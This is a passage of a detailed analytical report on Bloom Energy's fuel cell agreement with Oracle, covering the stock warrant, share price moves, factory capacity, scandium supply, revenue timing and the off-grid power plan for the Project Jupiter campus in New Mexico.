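Bloom's shares fell 29% in July, from $289.50 on the first to the month-end price of $205.81 given by Google Finance. Hunterbrook published two critical investigations that month, covering delays at Bloom's largest projects, its supply of the rare earth metal scandium and the performance of its fuel cells. Hunterbrook's affiliated fund had bet on a fall in the share price, and Bloom rejected the first report's claims about its finances and accounting. But Hunterbrook also cites a Financial Times report that Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that had been one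 of Bloom's largest known shareholders, had been sold after heavy losses on AI stocks. If a struggling fund had to sell its shares, Bloom's price could fall without any bad news about fuel cells.

The shares recovered most of the July losses by late September, then fell again in the autumn. Jadeja puts the decline at 29% over the month to late November, but the drop from the 23 October close to $170.59 is only 12%, because the shares had already fallen sharply around the third-quarter results. They fell for seven days in a row up to 20 November, rebounded on the 23rd, and were falling again two days later. FinanzNachrichten's *Bloom Energy: KI-Ausverkauf setzt zu* (2026) attributed this latest fall to weakness across AI stocks and an analyst's lower price target.

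Even so, on 23 November the shares were 95% higher than at the start of the year and 51% above the warrant price. The shares Oracle received would by then have been worth about $367 million, compared with $626 million on 1 May. By selling in May, Oracle missed the record high but avoided most of the later fall.

### What one day's price move can show

A jump in a company's stock price on the day of an announcement shows that investors learned something they liked and had not fully expected. Investors on the day of the April announcement had the same public documents as everyone else, so an outsider can't infer from the jump how many fuel cells Bloom has delivered or whether Oracle will order the other 1.6 GW.

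Bloom's shares also move a great deal on ordinary days. The 96.2% annual volatility in Bloom's own model implies a typical daily move of about 6% (96.2% divided by the square root of 252 trading days). If daily moves were normally distributed, the price would rise or fall by at least 8% on about one day in five. Google Finance gave a beta of 3.80 in September, meaning the shares have tended to fall 3.8% when the market falls 1%. An analyst would therefore have to subtract the effect of the market, and preferably of moves in other AI power companies' shares, before attributing a move to a particular piece of news.

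A one-day move in Bloom's share price can be misleading. On 24 September 2026, Reuters reported Oracle's force majeure notice about power for Project Jupiter. The next day Bloom's shares rose 8.3%, according to Google Finance. Investors may have decided that Bloom could sell the equipment elsewhere, or the shares may have been recovering from an earlier fall, so the rise is not evidence that a delay would be harmless. In October, the shares fell 11.2% the day after Bloom reported record revenue and raised its forecast, presumably because investors had hoped for more. That fall removed about $7 billion from Bloom's market value, more than Oracle's 1.2 GW order is likely to cost.

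The Oracle agreement alone was too small to justify the April rise in Bloom's stock price. Bloom's market value grew by about $15 billion between 9 April and the days after the announcement. At typical prices, the full 2.8 GW would bring in $8.4 billion to $11.2 billion of equipment revenue over several years, and only part of that would be profit. Even with service fees added, investors must also have been expecting orders from other customers, or have been buying AI stocks in general.

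### Is the deal circular?

Critics call an AI deal circular when a supplier gives money or shares to a customer that then buys from the supplier. The purchase raises the supplier's revenue and often its share price, which makes any shares the customer received more valuable. Critics worry that demand looks stronger than it is because the supplier is paying for some of it. During the telecom boom of the late 1990s, equipment makers such as Lucent similarly lent customers the money to buy their products. When those customers failed, the suppliers lost both the loans and the future sales.

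Bloom's warrant has some of these features. Bloom promised shares to Oracle, Oracle agreed to buy more fuel cells, and Oracle's gain grew as Bloom's share price rose. The main announcements also came in the three weeks between Oracle receiving the warrant and exercising it. Oracle therefore had a financial interest in how investors received the news, though this does not show that either company timed it to benefit Oracle.

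AMD gave OpenAI a much larger warrant in October 2025, alongside an agreement for OpenAI to use 6 GW of AMD's AI chips.

| | Bloom and Oracle | AMD and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | Up to 3.5 million | Up to 160 million |
| Portion of the supplier | About 1.3% | About 10% |
| Price per share | $113.28 | $0.01 |
| Conditions | None published after issue | Chip purchases, other milestones and rising AMD share prices, up to $600 |
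| Time to use it | Six months | About five years |

OpenAI's warrant lets it buy AMD stock for one cent a share, which makes the stock nearly free. If AMD's shares reach $600 and OpenAI meets every condition, the warrant shares will be worth $96 billion, which could pay for a substantial part of the chips. AMD's stock rose by about 24% on the day of the announcement, so the deal immediately made the warrant more valuable. The argument that the deal is circular is therefore much stronger for AMD than for Bloom.

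In one respect, though, AMD protected its shareholders better than Bloom did. OpenAI earns its shares in stages as it buys chips, while Oracle could have used its whole warrant without ordering more than it had already contracted. Bloom's shareholders gave up $626 million of stock and have no published guarantee of another order in return.

Bloom's defenders can reply that the warrant is too small to have created the demand. Even at $626 million, it covers at most about 17% of the price of the equipment Oracle has ordered, and someone has to pay the rest in cash. Oracle also has a practical reason to buy, because its customers want computing power sooner than the grid can supply the electricity for it. Bloom also deducts the warrant's value from its revenue, which removes at least part of the distortion critics worry about.

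The Brookfield ventures could form a second loop, because Bloom owns part of the companies that buy its fuel cells. This loop also appears to be small. Bloom reported that in the first half of 2026 it invested about $23 million in the ventures and recorded $376 million of sales to related parties. Most of the money for those purchases must have come from Brookfield, lenders or other investors.

The broader criticism is harder to dismiss, because Oracle's ability to pay for Project Jupiter depends largely on OpenAI, which in turn depends on investors and on suppliers such as AMD. Oracle spent $23.7 billion more than its operations brought in during fiscal 2026, and raised $48 billion in debt and equity. It has some protection because customers have prepaid for or supplied $75 billion of the hardware in its large AI contracts. But if OpenAI could not meet its commitments, Oracle would have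 less reason to order the remaining 1.6 GW, regardless of its gains on Bloom's shares.

The warrant looks more like an expensive discount than a sign of invented demand. Oracle's next order should be a better test of demand, because Oracle has already exercised the warrant and apparently sold the shares. If it orders a large part of the 1.6 GW without another warrant, the argument that the deal is circular will be much less convincing.

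## Building, installing and counting the fuel cells

Bloom has to make roughly 48 million ceramic cells to fill Oracle's existing order, and the full 2.8 GW would take about 112 million. These figures assume 25 watts per cell, which *Bloom's Big Lie*, the first of Hunterbrook's two July 2026 investigations, cites from a 2021 Bloom presentation. Bloom or its contractors then have to install the finished machines, connect them to gas pipes and cables, and start them. Bloom can record most of its revenue before those last steps, so its sales figures can include machines that aren't yet producing electricity.

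### From the factory to a running site

Bloom's factories are in Fremont, California, and Newark, Delaware. A cell starts as a sheet of zirconium oxide about as thick as a human hair, with a little scandium oxide mixed in to help oxygen pass through, according to Bloom's chief operating officer, Satish Chitoori, in *Demystifying Scandium Oxide* (2026). The factory adds an electrode to each side and stacks the cells with metal plates between them. Workers test the stacks and assemble them into power modules. Some parts fail, and Daldrup and colleagues, using cost models linked to the US Department of Energy, assume that 65 to 85% of the material ends up in working products.

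Meanwhile, construction crews level the site, pour concrete pads, lay gas pipes and cables, and install the switchgear. Trucks bring the Energy Servers, cranes lift them onto the pads, and technicians connect each one to gas, power and controls.

A large site repeats these connections many times. A permit document for Project Jupiter, published by the New Mexico Environment Department, lists about 95 shared desulfurization blocks and 2,275 exhaust stacks for 2.45 GW of fuel cells, or one block per 26 MW and one stack per 1.1 MW. Each block has two vessels in a row, so the second can catch sulfur that gets past the first.

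Before starting the machines, technicians check the pipes for leaks and clear the air out of them. They then heat the stacks slowly to protect the ceramic, and raise the output in steps. A site without a grid connection needs temporary power for the blowers and controls during this stage. Once the machines work individually, engineers test the whole plant, including how it responds when the load jumps or a unit fails. If the plant meets the contract, the buyer accepts it and commercial operation begins.

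Bloom may do less of the installation itself in future. Bloom Energy (2026) lists a move toward a "consult only" approach to installation, particularly at large sites, among the risks in its second-quarter results. Its installation revenue fell from 12.6% of product revenue in the second quarter of 2025 to about 5% a year later. Installation revenue can lag behind shipments, so the drop doesn't prove that contractors have taken over. But Bloom has little financial reason to keep the work, since installation cost it $52.8 million that quarter and brought in $51.0 million. If Bloom only advises at a gigawatt campus, the pace of installation will depend largely on the developer's contractors.

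### The 55 days in Utah

Bloom's best evidence of speed is its first Oracle project, which it promised to finish in 90 days and says it finished in 55. Sridhar says the site is in Utah, but Bloom has not named the data center or given its capacity.

Bloom also has not published the date from which it counted the 55 days. According to StatementDog's transcript, Sridhar told investors that Bloom had already delivered the power by its third-quarter call in late October 2025, so the 55 days must have begun by early September. If Bloom counted from 24 July, when it announced the order, the system was running by 17 September. If it counted from the day the first machines reached a prepared site, the whole project took longer than 55 days.

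Crews can pour pads and set standard machines in under two months, but a new gas main or a large substation usually takes longer, so the site probably already had an adequate gas supply nearby. Bloom also needed to have finished machines ready or a free place in its production schedule. Its chief financial officer, Simon Edwards, says Bloom reserves factory capacity for customers who need power within months.

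The air permit may also have been easy to get. Utah requires an approval order once a site emits 5 tons a year of a common pollutant, according to the Utah Legislature. Based on Bloom's data sheet, about 88 MW of fuel cells running all year would emit 5 tons of carbon monoxide. A smaller site could have avoided needing the order if its other pollutants also stayed under their limits.

The Utah site is probably smaller. In July 2026 Hunterbrook reported that the largest sites Bloom had disclosed were two 40 MW plants in South Korea, which together make up the 80 MW installation mentioned earlier. Bloom would have had good reason to announce the Utah site if it had set a new record.

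### From one site to a gigawatt

Using the 55 days to estimate how long a gigawatt would take to install requires the missing capacity figure. The table assumes that one team installs the whole Utah site in 55 days and then continues at the same rate.

| Assumed capacity of the Utah site | Time for one team to install 1 GW | Teams needed to finish 1 GW in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 15 years | 15 |
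| 30 MW | 5 years | 5 |
| 80 MW | 1.9 years | 2 |

A team can start building the next block while the previous one heats up, so these times overstate how long installation takes. But they leave out the time needed for the large gas pipeline, high-capacity switchgear and controls to coordinate thousands of machines that a gigawatt campus also requires. Adding installation teams cannot speed up approval of the pipeline.

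Small Bloom projects can take far longer than 55 days. The cloud company CoreWeave planned to have Bloom fuel cells running at a 14 MW data center in Volo, Illinois, in the third quarter of 2025, but Daldrup and colleagues estimated from satellite images that the site had only 1.6 to 2.8 MW of them in July 2026. CoreWeave, rather than Bloom, may have caused the delay.

According to the same article, Vineland had 30 to 39.6 MW of fuel cells installed in early July, about seven weeks after Nebius announced its contract with Bloom. However, a note to the article lists 96 cabinets of 25 to 43.75 kW each, which total at most 4.2 MW. The note probably means 96 complete Energy Servers, which would have a capacity of about 31 MW. If so, Vineland received roughly enough for a mid-sized site in about seven weeks, but this was only a tenth of the plant, and Nebius did not switch on the first block until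 October.

The Utah project is good evidence that Bloom can supply and start standard machines quickly on a prepared site, but it is little help in predicting the schedule of a campus that still needs its permit and pipeline.

### How much the factories can make

In 2025 Bloom could make about 1 GW of fuel cells a year, and it planned to reach 2 GW a year by the end of 2026. In April 2026 it told investors that its existing factory space could support 5 GW a year with further investment, according to Daldrup and colleagues. Bloom has since stopped giving capacity figures. When asked in July, Sridhar said only that capacity would not hold customers back.

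Bloom expands by copying whole production lines, which is quicker than designing new ones. It spent $231 million on expansion and other capital projects in the first nine months of 2026, four times as much as in all of 2025, 董 reported. Sridhar told Bloomberg that sales repay the cost of a new factory in six months. Edwards expects the new lines' start-up costs to reduce Bloom's profit margin in 2027.

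Bloom has to use some of this output to replace worn stacks instead of supplying new sites. Daldrup and colleagues cite an estimate by the investment bank TD Cowen that replacements take about 300 MW a year and will rise to about 500 MW within two years. The table subtracts 0.3 GW from the lowest capacity and 0.5 GW from the others, on the assumption that Bloom's capacity figures include replacements.

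| Annual capacity | 1.2 GW, all output to Oracle | 1.2 GW, half to Oracle | 2.8 GW, all output to Oracle | 2.8 GW, half to Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 1.7 years | 3.4 years | 4.0 years | 8.0 years |
| 2 GW | 0.8 years | 1.6 years | 1.9 years | 3.7 years |
| 5 GW | 0.3 years | 0.5 years | 0.6 years | 1.2 years |

If Bloom reached 2 GW of annual capacity at the end of 2026 and only then began giving Oracle half its output, it would finish the 1.2 GW around the middle of 2028. To finish by the end of 2027, it would have to make about 0.45 GW of the order during 2026 or give Oracle a larger share of its 2027 output, up to 80%. The full 2.8 GW would take nearly four years at half of Bloom's output. Bloom could give Oracle priority, but AEP and Nebius also have large projects with deadlines, so Bloom could supply all of Project Jupiter by 2028 much more easily if it expanded well beyond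 2 GW.

### Scandium and other materials

Scandium is the material most likely to limit that expansion. Bloom believes it is the world's largest consumer of scandium oxide, and China produces most of the supply. Since April 2025 China has required an export license for every shipment.

Bloom does not publish how much scandium it uses. Daldrup and colleagues estimated it from the thickness and composition of the ceramic. They arrived at about 25 metric tons of scandium oxide in each gigawatt of finished fuel cells, or 30 to 39 tons including manufacturing losses. A second estimate, from Bloom's share of the scandium market, gave 37 to 43 tons. The table uses 37 tons, the figure they adopted:

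| | Scandium oxide needed | Compared with 2025 world production of about 79 tons |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 GW | 44 tons | 56% |
| 2.8 GW | 104 tons | 131% |
| 5 GW a year, before replacements | 185 tons a year | 234% |

Oracle does not need all 2.8 GW in one year, so the article's suggestion that the world market may not have enough scandium for the agreement seems too strong. Spread over two years, the agreement would take 52 tons of scandium a year, about two-thirds of 2025 production. This would leave little for Bloom's other customers unless production grows, so the shortage is a more convincing objection to the 5 GW target than to Oracle's order.

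Bloom rejects the whole argument. In a July filing, Bloom Energy (2026) wrote that it has enough scandium for its backlog, does not depend on China, and sees enough supply for 25 GW of fuel cells a year. Chitoori says Bloom recovers scandium from waste from processing titanium, nickel, cobalt and uranium, and that titanium waste alone could yield several hundred tons a year.

Hunterbrook estimates that 25 GW a year would need 620 to 925 tons of scandium, around ten times what the world now produces. Either Bloom uses much less scandium than Hunterbrook thinks, or it is counting material that companies could recover but do not yet. On the July earnings call, Sridhar mentioned 25 GW of deployments but did not say "per year." Even a total of 25 GW would be almost nine times the 2.8 GW in the Oracle agreement.

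Daldrup and colleagues make a stronger case about China. They traced shipments from Chinese-linked suppliers through Thailand, Japan and South Korea, and a sales representative of one Chinese producer told them the company was Bloom's largest scandium supplier. Bloom could use Chinese scandium and still have alternatives, but it has not published the volumes that would show whether it does.

Hunterbrook's affiliated fund bet against Bloom and also held shares in NioCorp, which hopes to mine scandium in Nebraska and would benefit from a scandium shortage. Bloom's output kept growing through September 2026, so any shortage had not yet stopped production.

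More common parts can also cause delays. A Chinese manufacturer, Zhejiang Chunhui, told its stock exchange that it supplies more than 70% of the temperature sensors Bloom buys for its stacks. Another company could probably make the sensors, but Bloom would need time to test and approve them.

### What the 2026 results show

Bloom's revenue confirms that it is delivering much more equipment than before. The last row of the table shows product revenue divided by the typical price of $3,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt.

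| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $751 million | $1,065 million | $1,240 million |
| Product revenue | $653 million | $935 million | about $1,070 million |
| Operating cash flow | $74 million | $226 million | −$27 million |
| Implied new fuel cells | 160–220 MW | 230–310 MW | 270–360 MW |

The three quarters add up to roughly 0.7 to 0.9 GW for all customers. The estimate depends heavily on price. SemiAnalysis appears to assume about $2,000 per kilowatt, which would raise the total to 1.3 GW.

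Bloom forecasts full-year revenue of $4.4 billion to $4.6 billion, more than double the $2.02 billion that Bloom Energy (2026) reported for 2025. To reach that range, it needs $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion in the fourth quarter. Management told investors that where Bloom finishes in the range would depend on the timing of a few deliveries near the end of the year.

Oracle may account for only a small share of these sales. In the second quarter Bloom deducted $5.0 million from revenue for the Oracle warrant, or 1.5% of the warrant's total cost. If Bloom spreads that cost evenly over Oracle's equipment, the deduction corresponds to about 19 MW of fuel cells if the equipment totals 1.2 GW, or 43 MW if it totals 2.8 GW. Either figure is well under a fifth of what Bloom probably delivered that quarter. Bloom's sales to related parties, mainly its ventures with Brookfield, fell from $373.3 million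 to $2.8 million. Edwards said that the Vineland financing contributed meaningfully to the quarter and that one or two large customers at a time can dominate revenue. Bloom's record second quarter is therefore weak evidence of progress for Oracle.

In the third quarter Bloom made a profit of $250 million, but its operations used $27.1 million more cash than they brought in, according to EconoTimes' *Bloom Energy Reports $27.1 Million Q3 Cash Outflow Despite Earnings Beat* (2026). After capital spending, the outflow was $181 million. Edwards explained that Bloom collects some of its money well after delivery and expects this delay to tie up more cash as the company grows.

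Operating cash flow was about $273 million over the nine months, so one negative quarter is not alarming. Customers were also paying more in advance. Deferred revenue and customer deposits, which Bloom reports as one item, rose from $144 million to $445 million in the first half of 2026. This suggests that buyers, whom Bloom does not name, had committed money to new orders.

### Why revenue comes before power

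The data center may still be under construction when a financier takes control of the machines and Bloom records the sale. On the July call, Sridhar said Bloom had shipped machines for some customers but not yet supplied them with power, because construction was unfinished.

Suppose a financier takes ownership of 100 MW of fuel cells in March, a contractor finishes the pads and gas pipes in August, and the plant starts in October. Bloom could record most of the $300 million to $400 million of equipment revenue in the first quarter, even though the data center receives no electricity until the fourth.

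When payment is due after the sale, Bloom records a contract asset, which is revenue it has earned but cannot yet bill. Its short-term contract assets doubled from $179 million to $365 million in the first half of 2026, and it had another $63 million that it did not expect to bill for more than a year. These amounts don't measure how many machines are waiting to start, because a customer can also pay in full for equipment that is still idle.

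AEP's first purchase shows how long the wait can be. An AEP subsidiary agreed to buy 100 MW in late 2024 and had recorded $457 million of construction in progress by the end of that year. A year later, the total was $480 million. Daldrup and colleagues infer from this that the machines arrived long before much installation work was done. Their reading is reasonable, because the first figure equals $4,570 per kilowatt, enough to cover nearly all the equipment.

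### Counting the megawatts running for Oracle

Different public records cover different stages of the work:

| Stage | Useful evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom has delivered the machines | Product revenue and the quarterly deduction for Oracle's warrant | Whether the machines have left storage |
| Crews have installed them | Satellite images and local building inspections | Whether they have gas |
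| They produce electricity | Federal data on monthly generation and gas use | Who uses the power |
| Oracle or the owner has accepted the plant | A statement with the site, capacity and date of commercial operation | How well the plant will run later |

Federal data offer the best independent check. The US Energy Information Administration publishes an inventory of power plants, along with their generation and fuel use. The data do not name the fuel cell makers, so Hunterbrook matched the plants with other records. Using data up to December 2025, it found 126 Bloom plants in nine states with a total capacity of about 245 MW. Some are in Utah, but Hunterbrook does not link any of them to Oracle.

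Anyone who identifies the Oracle site can use these data to work out its average output:

average output in MW = megawatt-hours generated ÷ hours in the month

A 50 MW plant that generates 30,600 MWh in a 30-day month averages 42.5 MW, or 85% of its capacity. That would be typical of Bloom's older machines. Hunterbrook calculated that the median project among 234 in California delivered about 84% of its rated output. In New York, 37 systems fell from about 90% of rated output in their first year to about 80% by the end of their records. Most of the New York machines date from 2017 and 2018, so new ones may do better. If Oracle's 1.2 GW of fuel cells performed like the New York systems, they would produce 0.96 to 1.08 GW.

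Gas use is a good cross-check. At 54% efficiency, 100 MW of fuel cells needs about 16,800 million Btu of gas a day. A plant of that size that reports using much less is either running below capacity or has many fuel cells switched off.

Bloom's only public evidence so far that its fuel cells are running for Oracle is the Utah project, whose capacity it has not disclosed, and an April statement that deployment of the 1.2 GW had begun. If either company names the Utah site, outsiders can look it up in the federal data and see for the first time how many megawatts Bloom delivered in those 55 days.

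## The power plan for the Project Jupiter campus

Project Jupiter is the largest site in Oracle's plans for Bloom's fuel cells, but it has no fuel cells yet. The campus is near Santa Teresa, New Mexico, about three miles from a border crossing into Mexico. Its developers plan to install up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells and have announced no connection to the public grid, so the plant would have to cover every peak in demand and every breakdown by itself.

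### The companies and the site

BorderPlex Digital Assets, a developer with an Austin address, first promoted the campus and is building it with Stack Infrastructure, a data center company owned by Blue Owl. Oracle will lease the data centers for 18 years and OpenAI will use them, according to Cleanview's *Stargate Project Jupiter*. Doña Ana County holds title to the property and equipment because it approved industrial revenue bonds to finance the project.

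Yucca Growth Infrastructure, which applied for the power plant's air permit, appears to be part of BorderPlex. The New Mexico Environment Department's *Statement of Basis* (2026), a draft analysis of the application, calls BorderPlex the parent company. Bloom will supply and operate the plant, according to the department's *10883 Yucca Growth Infrastructure-YGI Microgrid Modeling Review Report* (2026).

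The campus covers 1,400 acres, according to Fierce Network's *Oracle does damage control after New Mexico data center backlash*, and will have four data center buildings. The often-quoted $165 billion cost is an upper limit over 30 years. The developers plan to invest $50 billion of it in the first five years, the environmental news site Deceleration reported.

Construction began slowly in September 2025. Satellite images from April 2026 showed foundations but no structures, and Cleanview concluded that the first buildings were unlikely to open before mid-2027. At Oracle's Abilene campus, by comparison, the first building shell was up six months after crews cleared the land, and the first 200 MW were running nine months later.

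In September, Oracle told county commissioners that construction jobs had increased 34% since July and that 988 New Mexicans were working on site, according to KRWG's *Oracle representatives update Doña Ana County Board of Commissioners on Project Jupiter* (2026). The data center was still under construction in mid-October, when Casillas toured it for *ABC-7 gets behind-the-scenes look at Project Jupiter data center construction site* (2026). Gentin reported that week that crews were working near the cooling equipment.

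Oracle put overall construction at 26% complete in September, according to *Oracle пообещала 2 ГВт возобновляемой энергии для Нью-Мексико* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on a Russian technology site. That figure could refer to spending, floor area or labor, but it cannot include much of the power plant. In May the New Mexico Environment Department reminded Yucca that state rules forbid any construction or installation before the permit is issued.

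### From turbines to fuel cells

When county commissioners approved the bonds in September 2025, the developers told them to expect a power plant of 700 to 900 MW in the first phase, and up to 1 GW. Two months later, Acoma LLC, a BorderPlex affiliate, applied for permits for more than twice that capacity. It proposed 41 gas turbines on two sites, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *Project Jupiter permit applications forecast massive carbon fuel use*. El Chuqueño's *The Santa Teresa Data Center* reported that Acoma listed the same street address as BorderPlex.

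Cleanview puts the turbines' combined capacity at 2,210 MW, though later documents suggest up to 2.8 GW. It matches their specifications to large GE models that produce more than 200 MW each, but 41 turbines with a combined capacity of 2.2 to 2.8 GW would average only 54 to 68 MW. The applications described two possible configurations, so the developers had probably not chosen a turbine model.

On 27 April 2026 they replaced both turbine sites with a single fuel cell plant.

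| | Turbine design (November 2025) | Fuel cell design (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main equipment | 41 simple-cycle gas turbines | More than 7,500 Energy Servers of 325 or 260 kW |
| Capacity | 2.2–2.8 GW | 2.46 GW |
| Backup | Diesel generators | Spare fuel cells |
| Layout | Two sites about 1.25 miles apart | One site of about 300 acres |
| Nitrogen oxides | 499 tons a year | 37 tons a year |
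| Greenhouse gases | 12.7 million metric tons a year | 8.0 million metric tons a year |
| Water for making power | More, according to Oracle | Very little after the first fill, according to Oracle |
| Noise | More, according to Bloom | Less, according to Bloom |

The 300-acre figure comes from the fence-line coordinates in the state's modeling review. Inside the fence, 425 housings about 25 feet high would hold the fuel cells, which works out to nearly 6 MW each.

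Oracle says the new design cuts nitrogen oxides by about 92%, which matches the figures in the applications. The two turbine applications total 498.9 tons a year, and the fuel cell application lists 37.2 tons, a reduction of 92.5%. Both figures are forecasts, and nobody has measured emissions from a Bloom plant anywhere near this size. The fuel cell figure almost certainly comes from Bloom. At the 0.003 lb per MWh in Bloom's data sheet, 2.462 GW running all year would emit 32.4 tons, and adding a 15% safety margin gives 37.2. The same calculation for carbon monoxide gives exactly the 161.2 tons listed in the application.

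Greenhouse gas emissions would fall much less, by about 37%, not counting the output limit Oracle proposed in October. David Baake, an environmental attorney critical of the project, gave the Albuquerque Journal the figure of 12.7 million tons for the turbines. Environmental groups told KUNR (2026) that the redesign was not enough.

The claim about noise has the least support. Bloom Energy's *Powering AI Data Centers* (2026), published on Oracle's website, describes fuel cells in general as quieter. That is plausible because they have no engine or turbine, but each unit has blowers, and thousands of them together could still be audible. Measuring sound at the fence before and after the plant starts would test the claim.

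Fierce Network attributes the switch to fuel cells to public concern about emissions and water. ConstructConnect's *Oracle Drops Gas-Turbine Plan for Its Massive Project Jupiter* notes that it also followed setbacks for the gas supply, but those cannot be the whole reason, because fuel cells need a pipeline too. The air permit probably also mattered. Each of the two turbine sites would have stayed just under the 250-ton nitrogen oxide threshold for a stricter federal review, and critics accused the developers of splitting the plant to avoid that review. BorderPlex said it planned two sites because of the shape of the available land. The fuel cells fit on one site and stay far below the threshold.

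Removing the diesel generators makes the plant cleaner but leaves it with less backup power. The draft permit allows only fuel cells to supply power, and the New Mexico Environment Department specifically rules out temporary generators. Startup power for the blowers and controls would therefore have to come from batteries or a small utility line.

The department also has doubts about scale. Of the other Bloom projects it reviewed, the largest in operation is a 24.9 MW plant in Delaware, about one-hundredth the size of this one. The department reserved the right to reconsider whether the technology can do the job. If Yucca later adds turbines or engines, the whole plant may face the stricter federal review as if construction had not begun.

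### Sizing a plant with no grid behind it

An isolated campus has to own all of its reserves, so its installed capacity must be higher than its largest expected load.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* estimates that the campus's computers will need 1.75 GW by the end of 2028. According to Cleanview, Epoch's estimate for the whole campus is 2.2 GW, which implies that cooling and electrical losses add about 26% to the computers' demand.

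The fuel cells will not all produce their rated output, because the stacks wear out and technicians have to take units out of service. Yucca expects to replace each power module about once every five years, so technicians would service about 29 of the more than 7,500 Energy Servers each week. They would also change the sulfur-trapping material in about one of the 95 desulfurization blocks each week. The other units keep running during this work, so the campus needs spare units but not a second plant.

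The table assumes, for illustration, that worn stacks reduce average output to 95% of the rating and that 3% of the units are out of service at any time.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | Epoch AI's estimate | 1,750 MW |
| Add cooling and losses | 1,750 × 1.257 | 2,200 MW |
| Allow for aging | 2,200 ÷ 0.95 | 2,316 MW |
| Allow for units out of service | 2,316 ÷ 0.97 | 2,387 MW |
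| Capacity in the permit application | | 2,462 MW |
| Left for larger faults | 2,462 − 2,387 | 75 MW |

On these assumptions, the plant is barely big enough. If aging reduced average output to 90%, the campus would need 2,520 MW of fuel cells, more than Yucca has applied for. Fuel cells rated at 2,462 MW would deliver about 2,070 MW if they ran at 84% of rated output, the figure Hunterbrook calculated for the median California project.

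The spare units should run alongside the others instead of being kept cold, because ceramic stacks have to heat up slowly. If all the units shared a 2.2 GW load, each would run at about 89% of its rating, and the rest could produce more if some failed. The campus also needs this spare capacity to handle sudden jumps in demand during AI training.

Oracle's October proposal suggests a much larger reserve than the table does. Oracle's *Project Jupiter Microgrid Cuts Permitted Emissions by 35%, Including Greenhouse Gases* describes a limit on the fuel cells' output that would leave the planned computing capacity unchanged. Oracle did not give the limit in megawatts, but if emissions fall in proportion to output, the limit is about 1.6 GW, and more than a third of the fuel cells' capacity would be reserve.

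A limit of 1.6 GW is hard to reconcile with a 2.2 GW campus. The limit may be an annual average that allows higher peaks. In a March letter to the state, Oracle wrote that actual power use runs below the design load, depending on the hour and the season. Or the campus may need less power than Epoch thinks. Epoch's estimate of 2.2 GW is almost the same as the 2,210 MW of the original turbine plan, so it may partly reflect the size of that plant rather than the needs of the computers. The exact wording of the limit in a final permit should show which explanation is right.

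### Electricity rates and water

Oracle promises to pay for its own power and the infrastructure behind it so that residents' electricity rates do not rise, as Lopez reported in June. The promise is credible as long as the campus stays off the grid, because it would not use the local utility's power plants or lines. Bowling (2026), in *NM Project Jupiter data center developers announce new plans for generating power*, described a single microgrid with no tie to an existing grid.

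A later grid connection would change this. Cleanview found no public plan for one, but the applicants left the possibility open. They told the state that the campus would need no backup generation beyond the fuel cells, except what a grid connection could supply. The state's analysis also lists El Paso Electric, the local utility, among the companies associated with the project, but doesn't explain its role. If El Paso Electric asks regulators to approve service for the campus, residents should look at who pays for the new lines and power plants. Oracle's promise also covers only electricity, so it would not help households if the plant's demand pushed up the regional price of gas.

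Oracle (2026) says the fuel cells use close to no water, and the chemistry supports this because they reuse the steam they produce. Oracle also says it will not use public drinking water to generate power or cool the data centers. Neither statement covers water used in construction or fresh groundwater from a private well.

Searchlight New Mexico, a nonprofit newsroom, reported from meter readings that an emergency well had supplied the construction site with over 103 million gallons of fresh water between April and the summer. That is enough for about 940 American homes for a year, at a typical 300 gallons a day each. Heavy use during construction does not mean that Oracle will break its promise about water use during operation. But residents worried about the aquifer could follow the well's meter readings after the campus opens, since the public utility's figures would not include water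 from a private well.

### Matching the campus's use with carbon-free energy

Oracle has pledged to match all of Project Jupiter's electricity use with carbon-free energy by 2031. Matching usually means paying for as much carbon-free electricity as a site uses, through contracts with solar or wind farms or by buying certificates for their output. The electricity itself goes to the public grid. The strictest version matches use hour by hour. The most common version compares only annual totals, so a company can offset gas power used at night with surplus solar power from the afternoon. Oracle did not specify in its October announcement which version it will use.

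On 8 September Oracle began looking for 2 GW of solar, wind and geothermal projects in New Mexico, to open between 2027 and 2031. Darth Sahara reported that the projects would not supply the campus directly and that its fuel cells would keep running on natural gas.

Two gigawatts of these projects probably would not be enough. Solar panels and wind turbines produce much less over a year than they would at full capacity, while a campus training AI models runs day and night. The table uses typical annual outputs of 28% of capacity for solar, 40% for wind and 90% for geothermal.

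| If all 2 GW were | Energy a year | Share of a campus averaging 1.6 GW | Share of a campus averaging 2.2 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 4.9 TWh | 35% | 25% |
| Wind | 7.0 TWh | 50% | 36% |
| Geothermal | 15.8 TWh | 113% | 82% |

Unless most of the 2 GW is geothermal, Oracle will have to contract for more plants or buy certificates from existing ones to reach 100%. Buying certificates does much less for the climate, because the existing plants would have produced the same electricity anyway.

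The pledge has also changed over the year. In March, Oracle (2026) wrote that it would add carbon-free energy to the microgrid itself, "such as solar and/or fuel cells," in support of New Mexico's 2045 climate goals. The campus's fuel cells will run on natural gas, so they will not be carbon-free. The developers had separately committed to 1 GW of renewable energy in two stages, by 2028 and 2032. The new pledge is for more capacity by an earlier date, but it does not require any of the power to reach the campus.

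A 2025 law exempts microgrids like this one from New Mexico's Energy Transition Act until 2035. The act requires utilities to supply 50% renewable electricity by 2030 and zero-carbon electricity by 2045. Oracle says it will meet the act's goals before 2045. To do that at the plant itself, it would have to change the fuel, capture the carbon dioxide or replace the fuel cells. Capture is technically promising because the gas leaving the anode is about 95% carbon dioxide once dried, according to the state's analysis. So far Oracle has promised $1 million for capture research, about 0.01% of what the fuel cells would cost at typical prices.

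County commissioners have questioned whether the renewable projects would reduce emissions at the site or benefit Doña Ana County (Willis, 2026, *Oracle's renewable energy plan raises questions over Project Jupiter emissions, local benefits*). They are right to doubt the effect on site emissions, because a wind farm elsewhere in New Mexico does not reduce the carbon monoxide or fine particles from fuel cells near Santa Teresa. The plant also releases the same amount of carbon dioxide with or without renewable matching.

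Matching can still reduce emissions elsewhere if Oracle's money builds plants that would not otherwise exist and their output replaces coal or gas power. Oracle's decision to look for new projects makes this more likely than buying certificates would. But New Mexico law already requires utilities to add renewable energy, so some of the plants Oracle pays for might have been built anyway. The best evidence that Oracle's money led to new plants would be signed contracts for named plants that had no other buyer. Plants in Doña Ana County would also bring some construction work and tax revenue to the people living near the fuel cells.

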